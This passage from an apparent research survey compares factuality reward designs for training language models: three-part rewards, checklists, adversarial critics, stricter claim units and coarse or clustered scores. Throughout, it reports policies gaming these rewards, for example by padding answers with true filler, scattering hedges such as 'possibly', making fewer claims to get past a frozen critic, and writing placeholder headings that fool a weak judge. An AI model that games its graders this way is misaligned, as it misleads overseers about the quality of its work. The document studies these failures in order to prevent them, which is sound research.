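| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
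| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training for precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers more often than not. The average number of claims fell slightly, from about 46 to 40, while the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, so the model did not gain precision by giving less detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues write that optimising for factuality alone taught their model to give much shorter and less detailed answers, but none of the runs in the table shows that outcome.

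The 1 in the denominator is part of the explanation. Amatya and colleagues point out that F/(T+1) favours more claims at equal precision, even when λ is zero. This strongly discourages one-sentence answers but has little effect on long ones. At a precision of 70%, doubling an answer from 20 claims to 40 adds less than 0.02 to the reward. The policy probably added detail mainly because the extra claims were more likely to be supported than its average claim at the time. Late in training, any claim with better than about a 70% chance of support would have raised the score of a typical answer, whether or not it helped the user.

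The next run supports this explanation. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model had inflated both measures with correct but general statements that were less relevant to the question. The size of the effect is still puzzling, because at λ = 0.01 the increase from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The table gives one result per setting and no estimate of variation between runs, so the five-point gain in precision may be partly due to chance.

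The relevance term had the clearest benefit. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding it raised the win rate by 11 points to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims fell by one. Also adding the small detail reward increased supported claims by 13% but lowered precision by one point and the win rate by 2.6 points.

With λ at 0.1, the model made 44.2 supported claims per answer, 88% more than the starting model, but the win rate fell back to 45.7%. Unsupported claims also rose, from 12.8 to 17.0, because the formula's reward for detail makes riskier claims worth adding. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 30, another claim is worth adding if it has a 65% chance of being supported when λ is zero, but only a 56% chance when λ is 0.1.

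Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with λ = 0 as their main model, so their headline results come from a reward with only two active parts. Results also varied across the six sets of prompts behind the average. The win rate was 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on Biography, but close to 50% on AlpacaFact and FAVA. On Factory-Hard, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, the largest gains on any set, but the win rate was the lowest, at 47.1%. One would expect this if some of the added claims were still filler, although the win rate alone cannot establish that.

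### Matching the length of training pairs

The same researchers also trained a model offline with DPO, using pairs of similar length so that it would not simply learn to write less. They sampled ten answers to each question and scored them all with VeriScore. They then chose the pair with the largest difference in precision among those that differed by more than 0.1 and satisfied |1 − preferred length / rejected length| ≤ 0.1. For example, a preferred answer of 280 words could be paired with a rejected one of 300, but a preferred answer of 200 words could not. They dropped questions with no suitable pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

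Supervised fine-tuning alone raised average precision to 55.9% but lowered the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO on the length-matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7. Length matching seems to have prevented a loss of detail, as intended, although the researchers did not publish a comparable run with unmatched pairs. But the win rate fell to 37.8%. Answers of equal length can differ in how closely they address the question, and the selection did not favour the more relevant one.

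The main online model had almost the same precision as the offline DPO model and a win rate 16.6 points higher, but its reward included relevance, which was not considered in choosing the DPO pairs. Online training for precision alone is a closer comparison, and its win rate was only 5.7 points higher than the DPO model's. Most of the apparent advantage of online training may therefore come from the relevance term.

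Pham and colleagues ran a similar test with copying. They built DPO pairs in which the two answers copied nearly equal amounts from the source passages. Training on these pairs still raised the share of copied text from 38.8% to 44.9%, compared with 53.4% for ordinary pairs. Answers also shrank from 74 words to 60. Matching pairs on one property reduces the incentive to exploit it but doesn't remove it, and other properties can still change.

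### What the measurements leave out

Neither the detail term nor the relevance term specifies which facts an answer should contain. A correct statement about the town where Marta Heller studied counts as much toward the detail term as one about her main discovery. The judge can rank one answer above another, but the ranking does not identify what is missing.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this objection by writing a checklist for each question of the points a good answer should cover, and scoring coverage from 0 to 1. They trained two models on an adapted version of the three-part reward, with λ and μ both at 0.1. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with no unsupported sentences rose from 21.4% to 30.8% and the number of factual sentences rose from 16.0 to 19.9, but coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.418. For the DeepSeek model, coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.223 and the number of factual sentences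 fell from 19.4 to 8.9.

These results are limited evidence about the original reward because the adaptation replaced F/(T+1) with a score of 1 for a fully supported answer and 0 for any other. A single unsupported sentence therefore lowered the score from 1 to 0, which favors shorter answers much more strongly than a small drop in precision would. This may explain why the DeepSeek model's answers shrank despite the reward for detail.

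Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked their results because of the cost, so the win rates rely on GPT-4o's judgments of another language model's answers. GPT-4o may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the smaller judge used in training. The win rate of 54.4% shows only that GPT-4o slightly favored the trained model over an 8-billion-parameter starting model, not that people would find its answers more useful.

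They also note that training against VeriScore could adapt the model to the quirks of that method, so they used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims during training and VeriScore's original, specially trained models for the final evaluation. This makes it less likely that the policy learned to exploit one verifier's errors. But both versions count supported claims in the same way, so a filler claim that raises the reward also raises the final precision, and changing the verifier cannot reveal that kind of exploit. Binary RAR's developers later trained a model with a VeriScore reward as a baseline. Amatya and colleagues also used the method for comparison and did not reproduce the published gains, though they trained for about a tenth as many steps.

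## Which finer checks on claims are meant to close the loopholes?

The three-part reward keeps the count of supported claims and adds other terms. Several other methods change what is counted. They discard irrelevant or repeated claims, penalize the policy for omitting facts, set stricter conditions for a claim, or check only the claim most likely to be false. Most of these methods give each claim a discrete label, either supported or not supported, sometimes with a third label for undecided cases. The reward for the whole answer combines many of these labels, so it can still take many values.

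### Discarding irrelevant claims

A relevance filter is meant to remove filler claims. A language model reads the prompt and each extracted claim and decides whether the claim addresses the prompt. SAFE includes this step. According to Amatya and colleagues, Song and colleagues objected that the filter also removes many verifiable claims, and VeriScore omits it.

If a filter becomes part of a reward, the score depends heavily on how rejected claims are counted. The padded answer about Marta Heller, with five relevant facts and 15 filler claims, scored 0.95 under F/(T+1). If the filter deletes the filler from both counts, the answer scores 5/6, or 0.83, the same as the unpadded one. But false statements about chemistry in general then go unpenalized, because the filter removes them before they are checked. If rejected claims instead stay in the denominator as failures, the padded answer falls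 to 5/21, or 0.24. This penalizes both padding and false general statements, but it also imposes a larger penalty when the filter wrongly rejects a relevant fact. One such mistake lowers the unpadded answer from 0.83 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 if the filter deletes the fact.

Such mistakes are common. In their audit of 300 claims, Amatya and colleagues also compared a language model's relevance labels with the annotators' consensus. The model was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so nearly half of the removed claims were relevant. The objection to SAFE's filter therefore seems to apply to this newer one too. A policy trained with this filter would probably lose some useful background along with the filler.

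### Removing repeated and trivial claims

A factuality score can count one fact several times even when the policy states it only once. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor with versatile talent in music and film. An extractor may split it into seven claims, including "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer", and six of the seven overlap.

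Core, the 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues, works between extraction and verification. It selects a subset of the claims and passes only those to the verifier. The selection solves a small optimisation problem:

maximise the sum of w_i over the selected claims, such that no selected claim implies another

A further condition requires most of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against extraction errors. The weight w_i measures how informative a claim is. Jiang and colleagues start from a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X exists", and estimate the claim's probability given each statement. The weight is −log p_i, where p_i is the highest of these probabilities. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with 0.05 gets 3.0. In their experiments, claims that follow outright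 from the list are not sent to the verifier.

Under Core, ten repetitions of "Biden is a human" contribute nothing. From "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", Core keeps the second, since it implies the first and has the higher weight. Core also deals with a policy that lists alternatives to raise the chance that one is right. Normally, the claim that a coin lands heads and tails is split into one true claim and one false claim, which gives a precision of 50%. Core selects the combined claim, which is false, so the precision is 0.

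With Core, the half-falsified biographies described earlier no longer scored higher than the originals when Jiang and colleagues added obvious or repetitive sentences. But they built Core for evaluation, and it has two gaps when used as a reward. First, an answer with a single informative fact still has perfect precision. Second, the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes were specific and different from one another, so Core would keep them unless a relevance check removed them first. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the weights by a yes-or-no relevance judgement, which brings back the filter's errors.

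### Charging for omissions

Unlike these filters, a checklist gives a policy a reason to include a fact. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one for each training question before training starts. The starting model answers the question eight times, a second model extracts the claims, and a third checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. A language model then removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced about 38 true claims per question to a checklist of 11.

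During training, a verifier labels each item on the list as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing. From these labels and a separate truthfulness model, Li and colleagues compute three scores:

- **Recall** is the share of all items that are consistent with the answer.
- **Checklist precision** is the number of consistent items divided by the consistent and contradicted ones.
- **Truthfulness** is the average probability of being true that the separate model assigns to each claim in the answer, without looking anything up.

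The reward is a weighted average of these three, plus smaller terms for general quality, format and length. The checklist labels are discrete, while the truthfulness scores are continuous even for single claims.

Li and colleagues varied the weights when training Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives precision and recall on LongWiki, a set of encyclopaedic questions, where 32 supported claims count as full recall. For the win rates, GPT-4.1 compared responses with those of the starting model.

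| Weights (recall, checklist precision, truthfulness) | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone again led to short, safe answers. The checklist alone did not improve precision, presumably because it did not penalize false claims about things not on the list. Using both raised precision by almost 12 points without reducing recall.

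It is less clear whether this required a checklist. In a second series of runs, Li and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned to reason. On LongFact, training on FActScore alone left recall at 41%. Adding a plain reward for the number of claims raised recall to 65%, with 76% precision and a 70% win rate. The full checklist method reached 67% recall, 78% precision and a 79% win rate. Most of the gain in recall thus came from rewarding the number of claims, though the checklist did better on all three measures. The recall measure counts any supported claim, so it cannot show whether the extra claims were on topic.

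The checklist does not prevent filler either. Suppose Marta Heller's checklist has ten items, and the truthfulness model assigns 0.8 to specific facts about her and 0.99 to general statements. With the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the answer with five relevant facts earns 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.78. The padded answer earns 0.85 because the filler raises the average probability. If the checklist includes the statement that she was a chemist, that statement alone earns 0.77, almost as much as the five facts.

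### A length penalty with a free allowance

Li and colleagues rely on a length penalty to contain padding. An answer of up to 850 tokens pays nothing. Beyond that, the penalty grows in a straight line until it reaches −1 at 2,048 tokens, and it stays there for anything longer:

penalty = (850 − length) / 1,198, for lengths between 850 and 2,048

An answer of 1,200 tokens loses 350/1,198, or 0.29, which is heavy because the three factual scores add up to at most 1. At this length, covering one more item on a list of 11 adds about 0.023 to the reward through recall, and each extra token subtracts about 0.0008, so adding the item raises the reward only if it takes fewer than about 27 tokens. An answer of 600 tokens could add 250 tokens of true generalities without a length penalty.

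The policy used the allowance. Its outputs, including the reasoning, grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, while the penalty stayed near zero. Some of that growth must be useful, since the model covered far more of the checklist. But the published sample answer to "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?" also has sections on her impact and her critics that contain few checkable facts. The win rates above 90% also call for caution, because Li and colleagues did not correct them for length and GPT-4.1 compared much longer answers with those of a model that had no instruction training.

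### Stricter units and a cap on errors

A financial claim can mislead even if only one detail is wrong. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly reported the earnings per share of Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese liquor company, as 70.86 yuan, but dated the figure 15 May when the retrieved document gave 31 March 2025. Their method, RLFKV, therefore defines a claim as a combination of entity, metric, value and time. A claim missing any of the four is invalid, which makes it harder for a model to pass off vague statements as facts.

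A language model extracts these units and marks each as consistent with the retrieved documents or not. The reward is the average of two parts:

faithfulness = exp(−η · min(errors, γ))

informativeness = 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the starting model's answer, otherwise 0

Here η sets how fast the reward falls with each error, and γ is the number of errors after which it stops falling. If η were 0.5 and γ were 5, an answer with no errors would score 1 for faithfulness, one error would give 0.61, two would give 0.37, and five or more would give 0.08. The score depends on the number of errors rather than their share of the answer, so adding true statements can no longer offset a false one. Each verdict is binary, and the total takes only a few values, at most 2(γ + 1) if γ is a whole number.

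The informativeness part is meant to stop the policy from avoiding errors by saying less, but it overcorrects. An answer that is one unit too short scores exactly 0.5 even if every unit is correct. An answer with enough units scores more than 0.5 however many are wrong, because the exponential never reaches zero. Since incorrect units count towards the required number, a policy that can't reliably supply the last fact scores higher by inventing one than by leaving it out.

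The gains were modest, and there was no sign of that failure. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 examples and had GPT-4o grade each answer as fully correct (100 points), partly correct (60) or seriously wrong (0). The average score rose from 86.5 to 89.5 on a public test of stock descriptions and from 90.2 to 93.3 on their own broader test. Without the informativeness part, the model scored almost as well, but its answers shrank from 13.4 units to 12.0 on the stock descriptions, while growing slightly on the broader test. Missing dates made up 55% of the remaining errors even though the method requires a date in every unit, which suggests that the extractor did not always apply the rule.

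Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward, 1 for an answer without factual errors and 0 for any other. The finer reward gave higher faithfulness and steadier training than this one. The result counts directly against the all-or-nothing reward, though it comes from one model on one test, in a setting where the evidence is always available.

### Checking only the weakest claim

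Wu and colleagues start by counting an answer as correct only if every claim in it is correct. The answer's score is the lowest verdict among its claims, so one false claim is enough to make the whole answer incorrect. But a false claim is hard to find without checking them all. If three of 30 claims are false, checking four at random finds at least one false claim only 36% of the time.

RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic) trains a second language model, the *critic*, to find it. For biographies, training proceeds as follows:

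1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic names suspected errors in each one, four in these experiments, giving the sentence and the false statement.
3. A validator confirms that the sentence really makes the statement, so that the critic cannot invent errors, and then checks the statement against Wikipedia with FActScore's verifier.
4. DPO trains the policy to prefer biographies in which the critic found no real error, and trains the critic to prefer suspicions that proved correct.

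In RLAC, unlike the other methods, the reward for the answer is binary, like the verdict on the claim. The answer gets 1 if it passes the critic's challenge and 0 if it does not. Adding true filler cannot dilute an error, because a good critic will still pick out the error.

The critic improves with training. In a biography of the theologian Amina Wadud, the untrained critic challenged the statement that she is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead picked out the claim that she led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, when the prayer actually took place in a church hall.

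Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, an offline method by Tian and colleagues (2024) that checks every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on 120 people and tested it on 50 others.

| Length and method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sentences, starting model | 12.7 | 5.5 | 69.6% | – |
| Four sentences, FactTune-FS | 13.3 | 3.6 | 78.6% | 168,735 |
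| Four sentences, RLAC | 13.1 | 3.4 | 79.6% | 38,400 |
| Eight sentences, starting model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Eight sentences, FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Eight sentences, RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 4.4 times fewer checks at four sentences and 5.7 times fewer at eight. The saving grows with length because only the critic's four suspected errors are checked, instead of about 17 claims in a short biography or about 30 in a long one. These counts exclude the compute used to train and run the critic. RLAC's accuracy leads in the table are only one and two points, and could be chance, since results varied between runs. In three repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% and FactTune-FS 79.3%, each with a standard deviation of under two points.

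The prompt fixed the number of sentences, which left the policy little room to shorten or pad its answers. Nothing in the reward itself encourages detail, so a biography made up of safe generalities would pass any critic that flags only real errors.

### Each check is another model

A relevance filter, an entailment test, a checklist verifier or a critic is itself a model that makes mistakes, and the policy can exploit those mistakes as it did those of the original score. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of two of their models. The checklist verifier was right on 73 of 81 English test questions, and the truthfulness model was right on 83% of claims in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. They trained the truthfulness model only on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. For one group of encyclopaedic training questions, Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted almost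 a third of the claims. The model was therefore not trained on claims of this kind, where a policy could most easily invent something.

A checker's average accuracy also understates the risk, because training steers the policy towards the cases the checker gets wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on eight-sentence biographies with a frozen critic. FActScore rose from 61.9% to 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% reached with a critic that kept learning. But the number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic, while it rose to 21.6 with the critic that kept learning. By the end, about 81% of the frozen critic's flags were false alarms, against about 60% for the other critic. The policy had learned to avoid what the frozen critic flagged, partly by making fewer claims.

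Retraining the critic protects against this only to the extent that the validator is reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended at 60.7%, slightly worse than it began. The validator stays fixed during training, and FActScore is also used for the final test, so a false claim that FActScore's verifier accepts would raise both the reward and the reported result.

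## Why might a coarser score be harder to exploit?

Coarser scoring gives the same reward to answers whose original scores are close together, on the assumption that small gaps come from style or scoring errors more often than from real differences in quality. Unlike finer checks, which are meant to make the score more accurate, it leaves the errors in place and is meant to keep them from influencing training.

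### What GRPO does with a gap of 0.02

Suppose the policy writes two equally good answers, and the scoring system gives them 0.80 and 0.82 because the second is slightly more polished. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1. Scores of 0 and 1 would produce the same update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. If a coarser score gives both answers 1, both advantages are zero, so the update doesn't favor the more polished answer.

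*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as quality plus noise. When the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the standard deviation of their rewards comes from noise, and dividing by it turns that noise into full-sized advantages. Removing the division improved both win rates and the variety of answers with a reward model trained on preference pairs, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the same problem in image generation an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

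The division can also cancel the small weight that a developer gives to a minor part of the reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received a small extra reward at each step. Changing that reward's weight tenfold had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every weight.

Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, gives the two answers advantages of −0.01 and +0.01. Answers scored 0 and 1 would get −0.5 and +0.5, so that gap counts 50 times as much as the polish. This weakens the case for a coarser score but doesn't remove it, because a consistent preference for polish adds up over many groups, while random errors tend to cancel out. With a KL weight of 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the polished answer rather than the other by about 7.4. Equal rewards would leave those odds unchanged.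 Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, and their policy still learned to add filler.

Binary rewards also limit how much dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a difference. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half succeed and 0.33 when only one does, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a reward for recommendation systems that averages 40 people's votes, where the division can magnify a single vote up to 40 times. One training run with the averaged reward diverged after about 850 steps, but a run on another model with a control on length did not, so the paper presents the 40-fold figure as a worst case.

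A coarser score has a drawback, because the policy can't learn to prefer one answer over another when both get the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends partial credit so that the policy can learn that a near-miss is better than a wild guess, but concedes that a graded reward offers more ways to cheat. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a right-or-wrong reward, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, while accuracy levelled off. A zero advantage loses useful signal only when the answers differ in quality, so the case for coarser scores depends on how often small differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

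### Discriminative ability and specificity

*Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026) defines two measures of a reward model, both based on pairs of answers to the same prompt. When one answer is better, *discriminative ability* is the probability that its reward is higher by more than a tolerance ε. When the answers are equally good, *specificity* is the probability that their rewards differ by less than ε. A reward model with low specificity is *oversensitive*, meaning it gives different scores to equally good answers. A test cannot detect oversensitivity if one answer is better in every pair.

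In the paper's simplest model, answers are either bad (quality 0) or good (quality 1), and

reward = s · quality + constant + noise

The noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and +s/2. If s is 1 and the constant is 0, bad answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer therefore outscores every bad one, but two good answers almost never get the same score. With ε measured as a fraction of s, the two measures are

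discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

| | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, ε = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Raw reward, ε = 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Raw reward, ε = 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Threshold halfway between the levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A larger tolerance ε ignores more noise but also misses more real differences. The average peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. A threshold at 0.5 separates the two kinds of answer perfectly and gives all answers of the same kind the same reward. GRPO applies no tolerance, so ε = 0 is closest to what happens in training.

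Noise in real reward models has no fixed limit, so an appendix repeats the analysis with normally distributed noise. Suppose the two quality levels are two standard deviations apart and ε is 0.1. A threshold then lowers discriminative ability from 0.90 to 0.71 and raises specificity from 0.11 to 0.73. The paper proves that the average of the two improves at every noise level and for every tolerance below 1, though sometimes by little more than 0.01. The benefit disappears as the raw reward approaches perfection.

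### Grouping answers by uncertainty

In practice, nobody knows where the threshold should be. The paper's algorithm, *reward clustering*, estimates which reward differences are too small to trust. It uses *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the same input through a network several times, switching off a few randomly chosen units each time, and measures how much the output changes. The reward model needs no further training.

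1. The reward model scores each answer in the group four times, with a 2% chance of switching off any unit. The variation gives a standard deviation for each score.
2. For every pair of answers, the algorithm treats the two rewards as normally distributed and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a margin Δ.
3. It merges answers into clusters, requiring this probability to exceed a cutoff p* for every pair within a cluster.
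4. It ranks the clusters by average score, and each answer's new reward is the rank of its cluster.

Suppose three answers score 20, 18 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 3. For two of the reward models tested, both from the Skywork series, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. The probability of a difference below 10 is 0.97 for the first two answers but only 0.12 for the last two. The algorithm therefore puts the first two in one cluster, and the three rewards become 1, 1 and 0. If the scores were 20, 18 and 17, all three answers would share a cluster and produce no update, while GRPO on the raw scores would assign advantages of +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07.

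The ranks discard the size of the gaps between clusters, so a narrow gap counts as much as a wide one. Δ and p* were chosen for each reward model using just 13 handwritten prompts. Clustering made GRPO training about 15% slower.

They first tested it on the "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each prompt has one or more acceptable answers and at least three wrong ones. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has several equally good answers. For each prompt, they set ε to a tenth of the range of scores. The table shows results before and after clustering, and the last column gives the share of prompts on which every acceptable answer outscored every wrong one.

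| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

The average of discriminative ability and specificity rose for all four models, by 1.5 to 11.4 points. The last column shows the drawback, which is that a single tie between an acceptable and a wrong answer prevents perfect separation.

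Making the reward coarser did not help by itself. A binary reward with its threshold at the median did worse than the raw scores. Its average was lower for every model, and its discriminative ability was only 66% to 68%. The median splits the answers in half regardless of how many are good, so it often separates equally good answers or groups good answers with bad ones.

### What clustering did in training

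The researchers built reward models with a known flaw to see whether a policy would exploit a harmless-looking preference. Most of the preference pairs compared a response that followed an instruction correctly with one that did not. The rest, 10% of one dataset and 20% of another, compared two equally correct responses and favoured the one that hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

With 20%, training on the raw reward first improved correctness, then reduced it as the policy hedged increasingly. The policy eventually inserted "possibly" throughout its answer to a riddle. With clustering, the policy hedged less and kept its correctness, and its answer to the riddle did not change between steps 64 and 112. With 10%, performance under the raw reward also declined, but less severely. Clipping extreme rewards worked well with 10% but failed badly with 20%. These are the paper's most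 direct results on reward hacking, and the policies could gain reward from hedging just as a factuality policy gains it from polish.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four existing reward models on instructions, mathematics problems and ordinary user requests. They used two KL weights, with three runs for each combination, and tested the trained models on IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K and MATH. Before this training, the model scored 77.5% on IFEval, 77.3% on GSM8K and 47.2% on MATH. Clustering improved the score by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted the other 14 as ties.

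One of those ties is a large drop in the average MATH score, from 51.6% to 33.4%, with Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty. The score fell because the policy in one run answered the examples in the prompt instead of the test question. The runs varied too much for the drop to be statistically significant. According to the paper, the same failure also occurred without clustering.

A stronger KL penalty did more than clustering in some cases. The table shows MATH scores for two of the reward models.

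| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |

With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, training on raw rewards left the model well below its starting score, and clustering recovered most of the loss. Strengthening the KL penalty recovered all of the loss, and clustering then added only half a point. The experiments did not test factuality, and they used one base model and only GRPO, so they do not show whether clustering would still help with Dr. GRPO.

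### Do the assumptions fit factual answers?

In theory, a coarse score works perfectly only if answers fall into a few quality levels, the noise is smaller than half the distance between levels, and a threshold lies in the gap. A factual answer to a short question may meet these conditions because it is usually either right or wrong. A biography with 25 claims can have anywhere from 0 to 25 correct, which gives 26 levels one claim apart, so the noise would have to be smaller than half a claim.

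VeriScore's errors are larger than that. Amatya and colleagues found that it agreed with annotators 84% of the time. If its errors are independent, the number of supported claims in a 25-claim biography would have a standard deviation of about 1.8. Levels would have to be about seven claims apart for half the gap between them to cover two standard deviations. That allows perhaps four levels, and nothing makes real biographies cluster with their counts near those levels.

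The four biographies used earlier to explain GRPO had 21, 18, 17 and 14 correct claims. A threshold at a precision of 0.70 gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second and third differ by only one claim, but the threshold changes their advantages from +0.2 and −0.2 to +1 and −1. The third and fourth differ by three claims and now receive the same advantage. With Dr. GRPO, the threshold magnifies the gap in advantage between the second and third even more, from 0.04 to 1. A threshold on VeriScore's precision would have the same problem of magnifying small differences whenever answers fall close to it.

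A threshold reduces the incentive to add polish when few answers score just below it. Suppose polish adds 0.02 to every score. Under the raw score, the average reward rises by 0.02. Under a threshold, only answers less than 0.02 below it benefit. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those are 2% of the answers, each gaining a full point, so the average again rises by 0.02. But if scores cluster around 0.2 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.55 falls in the gap between the clusters, so hardly any answer crosses it and the average gain is close to zero.

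A policy can also add polish until its score crosses the threshold. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a reward is hackable if one policy can earn more than another while its true quality is lower. For example, one policy writes unpolished answers with a true quality of 0.74, and another writes answers with a true quality of 0.70 but adds polish that raises their score to 0.76. The second policy earns more under the raw score, and with a threshold at 0.75 it earns 1 while the better policy earns 0.

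The paper's combined measure also gives equal weight to discriminative ability and specificity. Equal weighting is reasonable when there are only two quality levels, because at least half of randomly drawn pairs are then equally good. With 26 levels, far fewer pairs are equally good, so missing a real difference matters more. Binary RAR needs no precision threshold, but it gives an answer with one contradiction the same reward as an answer with ten.

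### Yes-or-no criteria

Another approach is to ask yes-or-no questions instead of making the overall score coarse. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), short for Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback, trains a reward model to take a conversation, an answer and a principle, and reply yes or no to whether the answer satisfies the principle. To create the training labels, a language model extracts principles from written human feedback, such as accuracy of information or readability of code, and records whether, according to the feedback, the answer satisfies each one.

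A narrow question leaves less room for a general preference for length or polish to affect the verdict, and a developer can choose which principles to reward. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that their reward models can outperform conventional ones trained on the same amount of data. The reward models reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which test whether a model picks the better of two answers. The researchers also used RLBFF to train Qwen3-32B, which matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general benchmarks. All three benchmarks use LLM judges, so these results are weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking.

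The preprint *RLBFF* (2025) calculates its reward from the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and gives extra weight to cases where that probability is close to 0 or 1. The reward is therefore not binary. Two answers that both satisfy a principle can receive different rewards, and GRPO can magnify the difference.

A reward that adds up many binary verdicts can still be hackable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions, each with a *rubric*, or list of weighted criteria. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward was the weighted share satisfied. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

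On the medical benchmark, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. At step 600 on the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of all criteria when the stronger judge rejected them, and rejected only 2.5% when the stronger judge accepted them. Many answers late in training consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" with little content.

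The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's score rose. The theory of discretisation deals with random noise, whereas GPT-4o-mini's errors mostly favoured the policy, which could learn to cause them. If the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, a coarser total cannot correct that error.

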